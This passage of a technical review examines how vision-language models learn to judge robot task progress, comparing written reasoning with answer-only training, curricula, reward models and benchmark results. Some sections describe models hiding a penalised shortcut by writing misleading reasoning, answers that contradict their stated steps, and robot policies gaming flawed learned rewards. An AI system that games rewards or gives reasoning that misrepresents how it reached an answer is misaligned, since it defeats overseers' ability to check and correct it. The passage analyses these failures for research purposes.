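A VLM fine-tuned on bare answers can still generalise well if the training set leaves out the hardest questions. Lu, Feng and colleagues tested this on image classification and object location. They sampled eight responses to each training question and called the question hard if all eight were wrong. A model learns nothing from such questions under GRPO but a great deal under ordinary fine-tuning, and much of what it learns appears to be harmful. On unfamiliar images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 57.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, 59.5% after GRPO and 62.1% after fine-tuning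 without the hard questions. Fine-tuning without the hard questions was also three to five times as fast as GRPO, including the time spent on filtering.

This filter might suit task-progress judgements particularly well. A model that guesses between two images gets all eight attempts wrong only 0.4% of the time, so when a pair fails this test, the model's answers usually consistently contradict the time-based label. In some of these pairs, the robot will have dropped the shirt and the label will be wrong. In others, the label would have corrected a real error in the model's judgement, so a developer should inspect a sample before discarding them.

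### When writing the steps lowers accuracy

Rewards for the answer don't require written reasoning. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *To Think or Not To Think*, trained Qwen2-VL models with GRPO in three ways: reasoning before the answer, reasoning after it, or no reasoning at all. They gave the models no fine-tuning on written reasoning first, so they tested only the reward stage of the alternative. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

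| Test and model size | Reasoning first | Answer first, then reasoning | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spatial questions, 2B** | 70.4 | 73.7 | 76.8 |
| **Spatial questions, 7B** | 80.4 | 81.6 | 80.7 |
| **Visual puzzles, 2B** | 52.5 | 64.7 | 70.9 |
| **Visual puzzles, 7B** | 66.6 | 80.5 | 80.7 |
| **Visual maths, 2B** | 44.9 | 48.5 | 48.8 |
| **Visual maths, 7B** | 64.6 | 62.0 | 59.1 |

Reasoning first scores higher only on maths with the larger model, where the answer may need a calculation that is hard to do in one step. The smaller model mostly learnt to write trivial reasoning that contributed nothing. On puzzles, the larger model scores 14 points lower when it reasons first, perhaps because visual patterns are hard to describe in words.

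Li, Zhong and colleagues also tested the models trained to reason before answering by having them skip the reasoning. Their scores on spatial questions and puzzles improved, but remained below those of models trained on answers only. Writing out the reasoning had apparently hurt performance both during training and at test time.

Tests that change only the prompt show a similar division between tasks. Jin and colleagues compared direct answers with written reasoning on 12 kinds of visual task. Reasoning lowered accuracy by 4.8% on counting objects and 4.6% on locating them, but raised it by 6.1% on maths and 4.9% on questions about several images. *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding a model for thinking more helped on complicated tasks and did harm on simple ones. In *Think or Not?* (2025), a small VLM answered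 52.1% of questions correctly with or without reasoning, and another 14.5% correctly only without it.

The result for several images is the most encouraging for the shirt, because the models tended to describe each image and then compare the descriptions, much as the STCR examples do. But *VIEW2SPACE* (2026), which tests models on combining several views of a scene, reports that forced reasoning lowered accuracy on some tasks. The reasoning was often long and repetitive and used little of the evidence from different views.

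Spatial judgements seem to gain least from written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026), Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues tested 17 models on 13 spatial benchmarks and found that asking for reasoning lowered accuracy by about 3% on average. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.7% when it answered directly and 59.7% when it reasoned. Other developers had used reinforcement learning to build eight models from it that were meant to reason better, but seven of them scored below the original's direct answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69.0% with reasoning and 69.7% without, so the problem may mostly affect smaller models.

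It is more certain that writing out the reasoning takes longer. Li, Zhong and colleagues needed 651 minutes for the 7B model's spatial training with reasoning first, and 155 with answers only. Generating four 80-token responses for each of the 16 million label examples in *From Perception to Planning* would take about 5 billion tokens, although reinforcement learning might need far fewer examples. The model also has to write its reasoning when it is used, which slowed the robot policies to about a third of their speed.

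On this evidence, a developer who wants quick, accurate comparisons of two photographs has little reason to require written steps. The STCR results seem to support this, since the model did much better after the label stage than when it wrote descriptions, but by then it had also trained on many more labels. The case for written steps is stronger when the goal is unusual or the judgement depends on several conditions. Written steps may also be worth the delay if a person needs to check the reasoning.

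### Can people rely on the written steps?

If a model answers only "image 2", a person can just agree or disagree, but if it adds that the hem is nearer the collar, the person can check that against the photographs. Such checks catch errors of perception, which are probably the most common kind.

However, a model can describe an image fluently without relying on it. Kancheti and colleagues replaced the images in their tests with plain grey ones and added the option "cannot determine". Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose that option 76% of the time when it answered directly but only 43% when it reasoned first. Given a grey image, one model trained in spatial reasoning wrote that a cave entrance was below the trees and gave coordinates for it. Jin and colleagues found that models re-examine the image less as their reasoning goes on, so later steps may deserve less trust than earlier ones.

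The answer may not follow from the steps either. Li, Zhong and colleagues found responses in which the model gave a different answer from the one its reasoning reached. In these responses the final answer was right much more often than the one in the reasoning, so something other than the written conclusion must have led to it. Response D in the shirt example is of this kind, and an outcome reward encourages it whenever the final answer is right. Putting the reasoning after the answer is quicker for the reader and often more accurate, but then the reasoning can't have influenced the answer.

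One remedy is to also reward reasoning steps that look sound or penalise ones that don't, but a model can escape the penalty by changing what it writes without changing how it reaches its answer.

If a developer penalised every mention of the arm's posture, the model could go on using posture but write about hems instead. Anyone who judged it by its reasoning would think it had dropped the shortcut. Rewarding only the answer avoids this pressure, but it also lets careless or contradictory reasoning through. Developers can still read the reasoning to find problems, then fix the cause in the training data, for example by adding pairs in which the arm's posture points to the wrong image.

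Written steps are also much easier to experiment on than hidden states. To test whether the answer depends on the description, researchers can edit the description so that the hem is nearer the collar in image 1, then let the model continue. If the model still answers "image 2", it may have used the photograph to correct the error, or it may never have used the description. Repeating the test with the photographs hidden would show whether the model can use the description at all.

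## Does the skill extend to longer tasks and sequences?

A task-progress judgement can get longer if the two photographs are further apart in time, if the verdict depends on more reasoning steps, or if a robot needs a new verdict several times a second until it finishes the job. In the STCR study, Yang and colleagues varied only the time between the photographs, and a longer gap makes the comparison easier. Text models can learn to follow very long chains of reasoning without writing them out, provided that the chains grow gradually during training. Other groups have tested progress models on whole robot episodes. The best models rank finished attempts well but judge individual moments much less reliably.

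### More time between the photographs

The images in an STCR pair are 5 to 16 retained frames apart. Yang and colleagues found that people and most models do better at wide gaps, and they acknowledge that wider gaps give clearer cues. Yet they describe the range as a curriculum of increasing difficulty, from fine visual discrimination at narrow gaps to "macro-level logical inference" at wide ones.

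Photographs further apart in the sequence are easier to order because the difference between them grows while the model's error stays the same size. Suppose the robot moves the hem of the shirt 1 cm per retained frame, and the model's estimate of the hem's position in each photograph has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of about 4 cm. The model would correctly order photographs 5 frames apart about 81% of the time, and photographs 16 frames apart more than 99% of the time.

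The reasoning doesn't get longer as the gap between the images widens. At every gap, the model uses the same fixed layout to describe two images and then compares them, without having to work out what happened in between. Even the widest gap covers only about five seconds. Good accuracy at 16 frames is therefore no evidence that the model can handle a long chain of reasoning. The pairs from longer tasks in *From Perception to Planning* are a better test, and the two-stage model did little better than chance on them.

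### More steps of reasoning

Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit*, studied how many reasoning steps a text model can learn to take without writing them down. Their models read a set of premises and name the next step of a proof. In one example, the goal is to prove that Eve is Alice's great-great-grandmother, and the proof has reached Alice's father, Bob. The premises name Bob's mother, Carol, and his father, George. Carol's father is David, and David's mother is Eve, while George's line leads only to Helen. The correct next step is Carol, but the model can only determine this by following her line as far as Eve.

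Huang and colleagues measure difficulty by lookahead, the smallest number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to identify the correct next step. Each round follows every branch one link further. The lookahead in the example is 3. If the premises named only one of Bob's parents, it would be 1, no matter how distant Eve was, because the model would have no choice to make.

The training problems use invented properties, such as "zorbi", so that a program can generate chains of any length. The loss covers only the answer, as in the STCR label stage.

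The curriculum changes the difficulty of the problems and leaves the kind of supervision alone. In stage k, the lookahead of each problem is a random number from 1 to

L_k = k · s

where s is the step size. The model moves to the next stage when it gets 98% of its last 800 training problems right. The number of invented properties grows along with the lookahead, which also helped. With the full set of properties from the start, the model completed a lookahead of 96 on a budget that otherwise took it to 128.

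With s = 8, Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% accuracy on new problems with lookaheads up to 256. A copy trained on the full range from the start levelled off at about 45%. The deepest problems have only two branches, so a model that found both candidates and guessed between them would be right half the time. An accuracy of 45% therefore suggests little or no successful search. At maximum lookaheads of 96 to 128, both methods worked, but training on the full range took 1.25 to 2.27 times as much computation as the curriculum.

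The size of the steps in lookahead matters too. Training stalled at a lookahead of 128 with steps of 64, and at 192 with steps of 32. It reached 256 with steps of 8 and 16. With steps of 1, it didn't stall but had reached only 145 when the same computing budget ran out. Huang and colleagues suggest that a very large step is much like having no curriculum. Deng and colleagues' models failed in a similar way when the written reasoning was removed too quickly.

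Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, so it can't follow 256 links one after another before it answers. It could join links in parallel, first into stretches of two, then four, then eight and so on, which would cover 256 links in eight rounds. Huang and colleagues measured the model's answers, not its hidden states, so their results don't show which method it uses. They do show that label-only training can teach a text model a task that seems to need many steps, but the model may not compute those steps in the order a person would write them.

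### Is there a ceiling?

Progress through the curriculum slowed as training continued. Pythia-1.4B spent 42% of its computation on its last five stages, from 71 to 75. Huang and colleagues found that the lookahead L after an amount of computation C fits the curve

L = L_max (1 − exp(−(C/C₀)^k))

where C₀ and k set the shape of the curve (this k isn't the stage number) and L_max is a ceiling that the model approaches but never passes. The table gives the fits for three sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text:

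| Model | Lookahead reached | Fitted ceiling | 95% interval for the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-410M** | 46 | 51 | 49–57 |
| **Pythia-1.4B** | 75 | 82 | 78–83 |
| **Pythia-2.8B** | 133 | 235 | 175–315 |

The largest model's ceiling is the least certain, because training stopped at little more than half of it and a curve with no ceiling predicted equally well how long the later stages would take. Huang and colleagues also tuned the training settings separately for each size, and the largest model had eight times the batch size of the others, so the ceilings depend on the training settings as well as the model. Size isn't the only difference between models that matters. Qwen3-0.6B has a fitted ceiling of 324, far above those of much larger Pythia models, but its ceiling fell to about 120 when it started from random parameters.

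To see whether the skill transfers to ordinary language, Huang and colleagues used a curriculum to train Qwen3-1.7B up to a lookahead of 48, then tested it on 14 reasoning benchmarks. They compared it with a model trained with the same amount of computation but no curriculum. The curriculum model scored higher on 11 of the 14 benchmarks, and eight of those differences were statistically significant. The largest was on ProofWriter, a test of deduction from stated rules, where the curriculum model scored 54.9% and the comparison model scored 40.6%.

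This evidence is encouraging but fragile. Each model comes from one training run, and the significance tests account only for the choice of test questions. The curriculum model's ProofWriter score went from 41.1% to 33.6%, 39.3% and then 54.9% as its maximum lookahead rose from 8 to 48, so a run that stopped a little earlier might have shown no benefit. The curriculum model also scored slightly lower than the comparison model on NLGraph, whose graph problems resemble the training task, though the difference wasn't significant. On nearly all the benchmarks, the models chose among fixed answers without writing out their reasoning, so the results don't show whether better lookahead makes written reasoning shorter or better.

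The curriculum made each new length learnable, but none of the synthetic tests went beyond the lookaheads the model had trained on, so they don't show whether the skill extends to lengths it has never seen.

### A similar curriculum with written reasoning

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, used a curriculum of increasingly long problems and let the model write out its steps. They chained grade-school maths problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. They trained Qwen2.5-3B first on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to five, rewarding only the final answer.

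Training on progressively longer chains raised accuracy on chains of five from 3.6% to 9.8%. With equal computation, training only on chains of five gave 1.5%, and training on a random mixture of lengths gave 0%. Much of the difference comes from the reward. At 3.6% accuracy, eight attempts at a problem all fail about 75% of the time, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Shorter chains produce some successes, and learning from these improves accuracy on the next length. For example, training on chains of up to three raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%.

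The benefit faded quickly beyond that. On chains of six, seven and eight, which were not in the training data, the final model scored 3.5%, 3.2% and 2.2%. The untrained model had scored between 0% and 0.8%, so the skill did extend to longer chains, but too little to rely on. The model also improved on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 5.1% to 10.5%, or about one and a half more problems. A model trained with reinforcement learning on single problems reached 6.9%.

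A chain of five here isn't comparable with a lookahead of 5, because each link is a whole word problem. Long chains are also harder than the accuracy on single problems would suggest. The untrained model solved 83% of single problems, so it would have solved about 69% of pairs if its errors were independent, but it solved 35%. Motwani and colleagues attribute the difference to skills that single problems don't require, such as keeping track of intermediate values.

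The equivalent for judging photographs would be pairs whose verdict depends on two conditions, then three, then four. For example, a packed box might count as closer to completion only if the heavy items went in first and the lid still closes. Widening the gap between frames does not steadily add conditions in this way.

### Turning verdicts into a reward

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a score for each moment, but the STCR model only gives verdicts on pairs of images. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues propose to derive one from the other with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning the results of pairwise contests into scores. A small network gives each frame o a score r(o). For two single frames a and b, the probability that a is closer to completion is then

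P(a ≻ b) = e^{r(a)} / (e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)})

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. While the robot practises, the VLM judges pairs of its recent frames at regular intervals, and training adjusts the scores to fit those judgements. Reinforcement learning then uses the scores as rewards. An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, also turned a VLM's pairwise judgements into a reward, according to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods.

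Scores have an advantage over separate verdicts because they put all the frames in one consistent order. If the VLM ranks frame A above B, B above C and C above A, no set of scores can satisfy all three verdicts, so training produces a compromise. This largely averages out random errors.

Systematic errors don't average out, and the robot will tend to learn to exploit them. If the VLM scores a withdrawn arm as progress, the robot can learn to raise its reward by withdrawing its arm without folding anything. The same flaw might lower accuracy on a fixed test by only a few points. Liang, Lin and colleagues describe the CriticHack experiment, in which training a robot policy against a fixed learned reward could raise the policy's success rate and also make it handle the wrong object more often.

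The sizes of the rewards are also hard to interpret. If the VLM always prefers a to b, the loss keeps falling however large the difference between their scores becomes. A large difference may therefore mean that the VLM finds the two frames easy to tell apart, even if little of the task is done between them.

Yang and colleagues haven't trained a robot with this reward. Their evidence is a figure in which their model's progress signal rises more steadily than that of VLAC, an earlier progress model. An accurate progress model would produce a steady rise on a successful video, but so would one that only tracked elapsed time. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) makes this point about tests on successful demonstrations in general, and recommends also testing on failures, reversals, pauses and recoveries.

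### Stopping a robot after repeated bad verdicts

Yang and colleagues also propose a safety signal. The VLM would compare frames as the robot works, and the system would stop or reset the robot after too many negative verdicts in a row. They don't choose or test a threshold, but their accuracy figures allow a rough estimate.

At a gap of 5 frames, the final model is wrong 17.6% of the time. Suppose the robot is making steady progress, the VLM makes 1,000 comparisons, and its errors are independent. The expected number of places where three false negatives follow one another is

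998 × 0.176³ ≈ 5.4

and for five in a row it is 996 × 0.176⁵ ≈ 0.17. Some of these places belong to the same longer run, so the number of separate false alarms is lower, about 4.5 and 0.14. At three comparisons a second, 1,000 comparisons take five and a half minutes. A threshold of three would therefore interrupt a robot that was doing nothing wrong almost once a minute.

The average error rate is slightly too kind to the model, because a monitor normally shows the images in time order, and the model is wrong 22.7% of the time in that order. Independence is a bigger problem. Successive comparisons share almost the same scene, so if poor lighting or a hidden gripper causes one error, it will probably cause the next. The last row of this table assumes, purely for illustration, that an error follows an error 60% of the time, with the overall error rate unchanged:

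| Errors in 1,000 comparisons | False alarms, three in a row | False alarms, five in a row |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent, 17.6%** | 4.5 | 0.14 |
| **Independent, 22.7% (time order)** | 9.0 | 0.47 |
| **Correlated, 17.6%** | 25 | 9.1 |

When errors are correlated, a threshold of five gives about 65 times as many false alarms as the calculation that assumes independent errors predicts. To choose a sensible threshold, a developer has to measure how errors cluster in real episodes, because average accuracy doesn't show this.

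A higher threshold also misses more real failures. *Event2Reward* (2026) gives examples of real robots suddenly losing progress and never recovering it, such as when a shoe slips from the gripper and stays outside its box, or a banana falls beside the plate. If the monitor compares each retained frame with the one five frames earlier, only five consecutive comparisons span the fall. After that, both images show the shoe on the table, and neither is closer to completion.

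To raise the alarm at a threshold of five, the model would have to get all five of those comparisons right. At its average accuracy, it would do so 38% of the time if its errors were independent. It may do worse on failures. At the 32.8% error rate of the *EgoTSR++* model trained only on successful recordings, it would get all five right only 14% of the time. A threshold of three would catch about half of the falls, but would also raise many more false alarms. Wider gaps between the images would help, because the model compares them more accurately and the fall stays between them for longer. But if the robot had picked up the shoe only a moment before the fall, images from before the pick-up and after the fall would look much the same.

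Other monitors use more carefully set thresholds. SAFE, described by Liang, Lin and colleagues, computes a running failure score from the internal features of the robot's policy. It raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold calibrated to how the score behaves on successful runs.

### Progress models on failures and unfamiliar robots

VLAC is the closest tested relative of the STCR proposal. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on more than 4,000 hours of video of people and robots. It takes two images and a description of the task, and returns a signed number for the progress between them. The labels come from the clock. For frames i and i + Δt in a video of T frames, the label is

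c = Δt / (T − i)

so going from frame 20 to frame 60 of a 100-frame video counts as half of the remaining work. Zhai and colleagues set the label to zero when the images are almost identical or the task description belongs to another video, which removes some of the misleading labels that time order produces.

They then used VLAC to reward a real robot arm on four tasks. Success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes, which shows that a progress signal learnt from time order can be good enough to train on. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the quality of the signal, because the policy had first learnt from nearly 100 human demonstrations, they also used VLAC to decide when each task was complete, and each success rate comes from only ten trials.

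VLAC's progress estimates transferred unevenly to unfamiliar datasets, and were much better when it was given one example video of the task. Zhai and colleagues measured the rank correlation between these estimates and the order of the frames, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.97 and 0.92 on two datasets that had contributed to VLAC's training. On datasets that hadn't, the example video raised it from 0.71 to 0.91 for one set of robot recordings, from 0.47 to 0.74 for a set filmed from an unusual gripper, from 0.17 to 0.64 for another robot collection, and from 0.05 to 0.44 for videos of human hands.

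When VLAC was given an example, its combined score for videos played forwards and backwards was 0.89 on successful attempts and 0.44 on failed ones, so it wasn't simply measuring elapsed time. This difference in averages doesn't mean that it can recognise an individual failure, though.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested that more directly. Its model learns progress from time order in successful videos and also learns to compare whole attempts, including failed ones. The next table shows what each addition contributed on recordings from unfamiliar scenes. "Ranking" measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well the final scores order failed, partly successful and successful attempts.

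| Training | Correlation with time, successful videos | Ranking of attempts | Success score minus failure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Progress from time order only** | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| **Plus comparisons of attempts** | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| **Plus failed attempts** | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column barely changes, while the other two improve greatly. A model can follow the order of successful videos almost perfectly and still give failures nearly the same score as successes. The STCR model's training data resembles the first row's, with labels based only on time order, so its high accuracy on successful recordings is weak evidence that it can detect failures.

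The test's 976 recordings cover six kinds of body, including human hands, and three were absent from Robometer's training data. VLAC, tested without an example video, scored only 0.17 for correlation with time and 0.08 for ranking. Robometer evidently generalises much better than VLAC to unfamiliar robots, although the Robometer team collected the test recordings.

In a separate test of failure detection, with 30 successful and 70 failed episodes, Robometer had an average F1 score of 0.81 and VLAC had 0.16. F1 combines the share of cases a detector finds with the share of its detections that are right. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues attribute VLAC's low score to flagging too many episodes as failures. This fits the scores only if F1 counts successes as the cases to find, since a detector that flagged every episode would score about 0.82 at finding failures. Robometer scored lowest on folding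 a towel, at 0.58. This task is the most similar to the shirt task, and its failures tend to be subtle.

Errors in the reward also affected what robots learnt. With Robometer's rewards, a robot arm improved from 20% to 85% on a simple task, compared with 55% using rewards from a rival model, RoboReward. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake.

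Developers may be able to correct labels based on time order without collecting failures. *UR-VC* (2026) matches each frame with similar frames in other recordings and averages their labels. If a crumpled shirt appears late in one video because the robot had to start again, but early in most others, its label moves towards the early value. In 150 recordings of a flattening and folding task, 98% of frames had a close match in another recording. The method depends on most recordings being efficient, because it would preserve a mistake that the robot usually makes.

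In the broadest comparison, Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to choose between them or filter out bad ones. Scores for individual moments tracked how much of the episode had passed more closely than the actual state of the task. No evaluator indicated when the camera had missed the view needed to judge the attempt. RoboReward was good at filtering completed attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress, so performance on one task does not reliably predict performance on the other. If the STCR model behaves similarly, it would be safer to use it first for sorting finished recordings than for rewarding each movement or deciding when to stop a robot.

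### When the images don't show how far the task has come

If a robot has to press a button eight times, a photograph taken after the second press looks the same as one taken after the sixth, so reasoning about the two images can't put them in order. In *ProgressCompass*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test from 24 tasks with this kind of difficulty. Sometimes the current frame hides an earlier event, sometimes it doesn't show whether the previous steps were completed, and sometimes the same event repeats.

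Five progress models, including VLAC and Robometer, had average errors of 15.6 to 31.0 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If progress rises steadily, always answering 50 gives an average error of 25, so some of these models were no more accurate than a constant guess, although they still put the frames in partly correct order. Models that could read the whole history also made such errors.

When Zhang, Wu and colleagues replaced the overall instruction with a description of the current step, and placed each estimate within the correct part of the task, the errors fell by 77% to 82%, to between 3.4 and 6.7 points. They conclude that the models can estimate progress but lack the right context. But their annotators supplied much of the answer. The episodes average 4.6 steps, and if the steps are of equal size, guessing the midpoint of the correct step would give an error of about 5.4 points.

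A stricter version gave the models the same descriptions but started each step from the model's own previous estimate. VLAC's error fell only from 24.4 to 17.1 points, because mistakes carried over from one step to the next. The error of another model, Robo-Dopamine, fell further, from 15.6 to 4.7 points.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues also replaced the human annotators with general-purpose VLMs. One VLM reads the frames and writes down the current step, the progress model scores that step, and another VLM checks whether the step is finished. This reduced the progress model's error by 63% without changing its parameters. The written record supplies a fact about the past that may be missing from the two photographs. If it is missing, a model that compares only those photographs can't recover it, however well it has internalised its reasoning.

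## Does the trained judgement hold outside its training distribution?

The STCR study's main test provides little evidence of how well the model judges pairs of photographs that contain everything needed for a verdict but look unlike anything it has trained on. The test episodes are new recordings, but they apparently come from the same robot collection as the training data, and the question is always the same.

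In appendices, Yang and colleagues also report results on four outside benchmarks and with a second base model. The trained model gains a little on questions about several images and nothing overall on questions about single images. They report no score for untuned Qwen on the other two benchmarks, so those results can't show what the training changed.

### Questions about several images

*MMSI-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant benchmark. It contains 1,000 four-option questions that nobody can answer from a single image. A typical question asks how the camera moved between two photographs, or where one object lies relative to another that appears only in the second photograph. People get about 97% right, and guessing gives 25%.

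Accuracy was 25.9% before training, 28.3% after the reasoning stage and 29.6% after the label stage. The next table groups the questions by type. Its question counts are estimates from the published percentages and add up to exactly 1,000.

| Type of question | Questions | Untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | After the reasoning stage (%) | After the label stage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Relative position** | 522 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
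| **Size and appearance** | 130 | 21.5 | 27.2 | 26.9 |
| **Motion** | 150 | 30.0 | 28.0 | 25.3 |
| **Several steps** | 198 | 25.8 | 26.3 | 27.3 |

With 1,000 questions, each overall score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Untuned Qwen is therefore indistinguishable from chance, while the final model is more than three standard errors above it. The 3.7-point difference between the models has a standard error of 2.0 if their errors are independent, so it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both models answered the same questions, which probably makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The difference would be significant if exactly one model was right on fewer than about 36% of the questions, compared with the 40% expected if their errors were independent.

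Even if the gain is real, it is small. If each model solves some questions and picks at random among the four options on the rest, untuned Qwen solves about 1% of the questions and the final model about 6%.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from questions about relative position. Accuracy fell in both motion categories, from 20.3% to 16.2% on camera motion and from 39.5% to 34.2% on object motion. These are differences of only three and four questions, so they could easily be chance. But working out what has moved between two images is about the closest task in this benchmark to judging progress, so transfer from the robot training should have been easiest to see there.

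Some of the benchmark's images come from AgiBot World, the source of the STCR training videos. These images may therefore be closer to the training data than the rest of the test, but Yang, Xu and colleagues don't give separate scores for them.

### Could the set-up explain the gain?

The study's scores for untuned Qwen match those of Yang, Xu and colleagues to the decimal in all eleven categories, so the STCR researchers probably copied those scores and ran only their own models. If so, untuned Qwen and the STCR models may have been tested with different prompts, image resolutions or answer-extraction methods, and training may not be the only reason their scores differ.

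Such details can matter as much as the reported gain. Untuned InternVL3-8B, another open VLM, scores 25.7% on this benchmark in Yang, Xu and colleagues' set-up and 28.0% in *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025). Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *OmniSpatial* that an untuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen averaged between 35.9% and 44.0% on a different spatial benchmark, depending on the prompt and scoring method.

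Comparing the two trained models avoids most of this problem, since the researchers presumably tested both the same way. The label stage added 1.3 points, which is less than the sampling error. It may have added slightly more, because the category scores after the reasoning stage, weighted by category size, average about 27.7% rather than the published 28.3%.

Yang and colleagues also describe 29.6% as the best average among the models they list. Their list leaves out two open models that had already scored higher, Qwen2.5-VL-72B (30.7%) and NVILA-15B (30.5%). Both leads are within the sampling error too, and both models are at least twice the size of the STCR model.

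### Single images

CV-Bench asks about single images, for example how many chairs are visible or which of two objects is nearer the camera. The study gives these scores, in per cent:

| Part of CV-Bench | Untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B | After the reasoning stage | After the label stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ADE20K images** | 68.56 | 65.09 | 67.30 |
| **Omni3D images** | 75.17 | 73.00 | 76.42 |
| **Depth questions** | 70.83 | 73.33 | 79.17 |
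| **Overall** | 75.07 | 72.34 | 75.27 |

The final overall score is 0.2 points above the starting one, which is no evidence of a gain. It does suggest that training on tens of millions of robot examples left the model's general spatial skills largely intact, even though fine-tuning on narrow data often damages other skills.

The depth score rose by more than 8 points, the clearest improvement on any outside test with a score for untuned Qwen. But accuracy on relative distance fell from about 79.5% to 73.7%, assuming the Omni3D questions are split evenly between depth and distance, as in the standard version of CV-Bench. The training seems to have improved one skill while weakening a closely related one.

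The reasoning stage lowered the overall score and the label stage restored it, which is surprising. The opposite would be more likely if written descriptions teach general visual features and bare labels encourage shortcuts. The answer format may explain this result. After the reasoning stage, the model had just learnt to describe two images in a fixed layout, which is a poor fit for a multiple-choice question about one image. The label stage then trained it to give short answers again.

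The set-up matters here too. *SpatialLadder* (2025) lists what appears to be an overall score of 79.0% for untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, almost 4 points above the STCR study's score for the same model. That gap is larger than any change in the overall score during training.

### Measurements from video

VSI-Bench, which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Thinking in Space*, introduced, has more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of indoor scenes. Its eight tasks include counting objects, estimating the size of a room and planning a route. For numerical answers, the benchmark gives partial credit. If the true value is y and the model answers ŷ, the score is

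(1/10) Σ 1(|ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ)

where θ runs from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and each term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If a stool is 80 cm high and the model answers 100 cm, the relative error is 0.25. That passes the five loosest thresholds and earns half a point.

The final STCR model averages 24.8%. Of the three other models in the study, VILA-1.5-8B (28.9%) and InternVL2-2B (26.5%) score higher, even though InternVL2-2B has only 2 billion parameters. LongVILA-8B scores lower, at 21.6%.

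The score for untuned Qwen is missing, so the effect of the STCR training can't be measured directly. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* gives 32.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which would mean that the training lowered the score by 7.5 points, but part of that drop may come from possible differences in the number of video frames and the prompt.

A score of 24.8% is also below chance, which is 34.0% on this benchmark. Chance here presumably means always giving the most common answer to each type of question, since random choice isn't defined for numerical answers. To match it, a model has to learn which answers are common, which it can do without images. In *Scaling Spatial Intelligence*, training InternVL3-8B on 800,000 spatial examples raised its VSI-Bench score from 42.1% to 60.9%. Training on the same examples with the images removed still raised it to 50.2%. A model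 may therefore score low partly because it hasn't learned typical room sizes and object counts.

The study reports scores for six of the eight tasks, leaving out room size and route planning. The six average 29.3%. If the overall average covers all eight, as it does for the other models in the table, the missing two average only about 11%.

Yang and colleagues see more promise in individual tasks, particularly relative distance, where their model scores 47.1% and the best of the three other models scores 32.1%. That result may come from very few questions. The scores for the three multiple-choice tasks in the table (47.1%, 31.4% and 29.4%) match 24, 16 and 15 right answers out of 51. If each task had 51 questions, each score would have a standard error of 6 or 7 percentage points.

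### Scores from a handful of questions

The signs of a small sample are much stronger for OmniSpatial, a benchmark whose test set has about 1,500 hand-written questions on subjects from traffic to geometry. The table sets the final STCR model's scores beside those that Zhang, Jia and colleagues published for untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which the STCR study leaves out:

| Subject | Untuned Qwen (%) | Final STCR model (%) | Simplest matching fraction |
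|---|---|---|---|
| **Manipulation** | 58.38 | 42.86 | 3/7 |
| **Motion** | 35.09 | 42.86 | 3/7 |
| **Traffic** | 50.12 | 41.67 | 5/12 |
| **Locating objects** | 45.33 | 53.33 | 8/15 |
| **Maps and routes** | 44.00 | 66.67 | 2/3 |
| **Geometry** | 29.42 | 38.46 | 5/13 |
| **The viewer's own perspective** | 64.51 | 75.00 | 3/4 |
| **An imagined perspective** | 37.35 | 66.67 | 2/3 |

Judging by other models' scores, the full test set has between 74 and 346 questions on each of these subjects. With that many questions, seven of the eight STCR scores are impossible. For example, STCR's score on imagined perspectives is 66.67%, but 55 right answers out of 83 would give 66.27% and 56 would give 67.47%. Averaging five runs, as Zhang, Jia and colleagues do, doesn't produce these seven scores either. The STCR researchers must have used a different set of questions, most likely a small subset.

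If each sample is the smallest that could produce its reported score, the model got 31 of 64 questions right. Untuned Qwen, at its published accuracy on each subject, would be expected to get about 28 right. That difference of three questions is less than one standard error. The samples could be multiples of these sizes, but even if they were twice as large, the manipulation score would come from only 14 questions.

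Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe OmniSpatial as one of the two benchmarks where the gains are clearest. They compare their model only with random choice, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. Both GPT scores come from what Zhang, Jia and colleagues call blind evaluation, in which a model answers without seeing the images. Beating them shows that the STCR model can use the images, but untuned Qwen can too. On manipulation, the subject closest to the robot videos, the trained model scores 15 points below untuned Qwen, but there are too few questions for the gap to be evidence of harm.

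### A second base model

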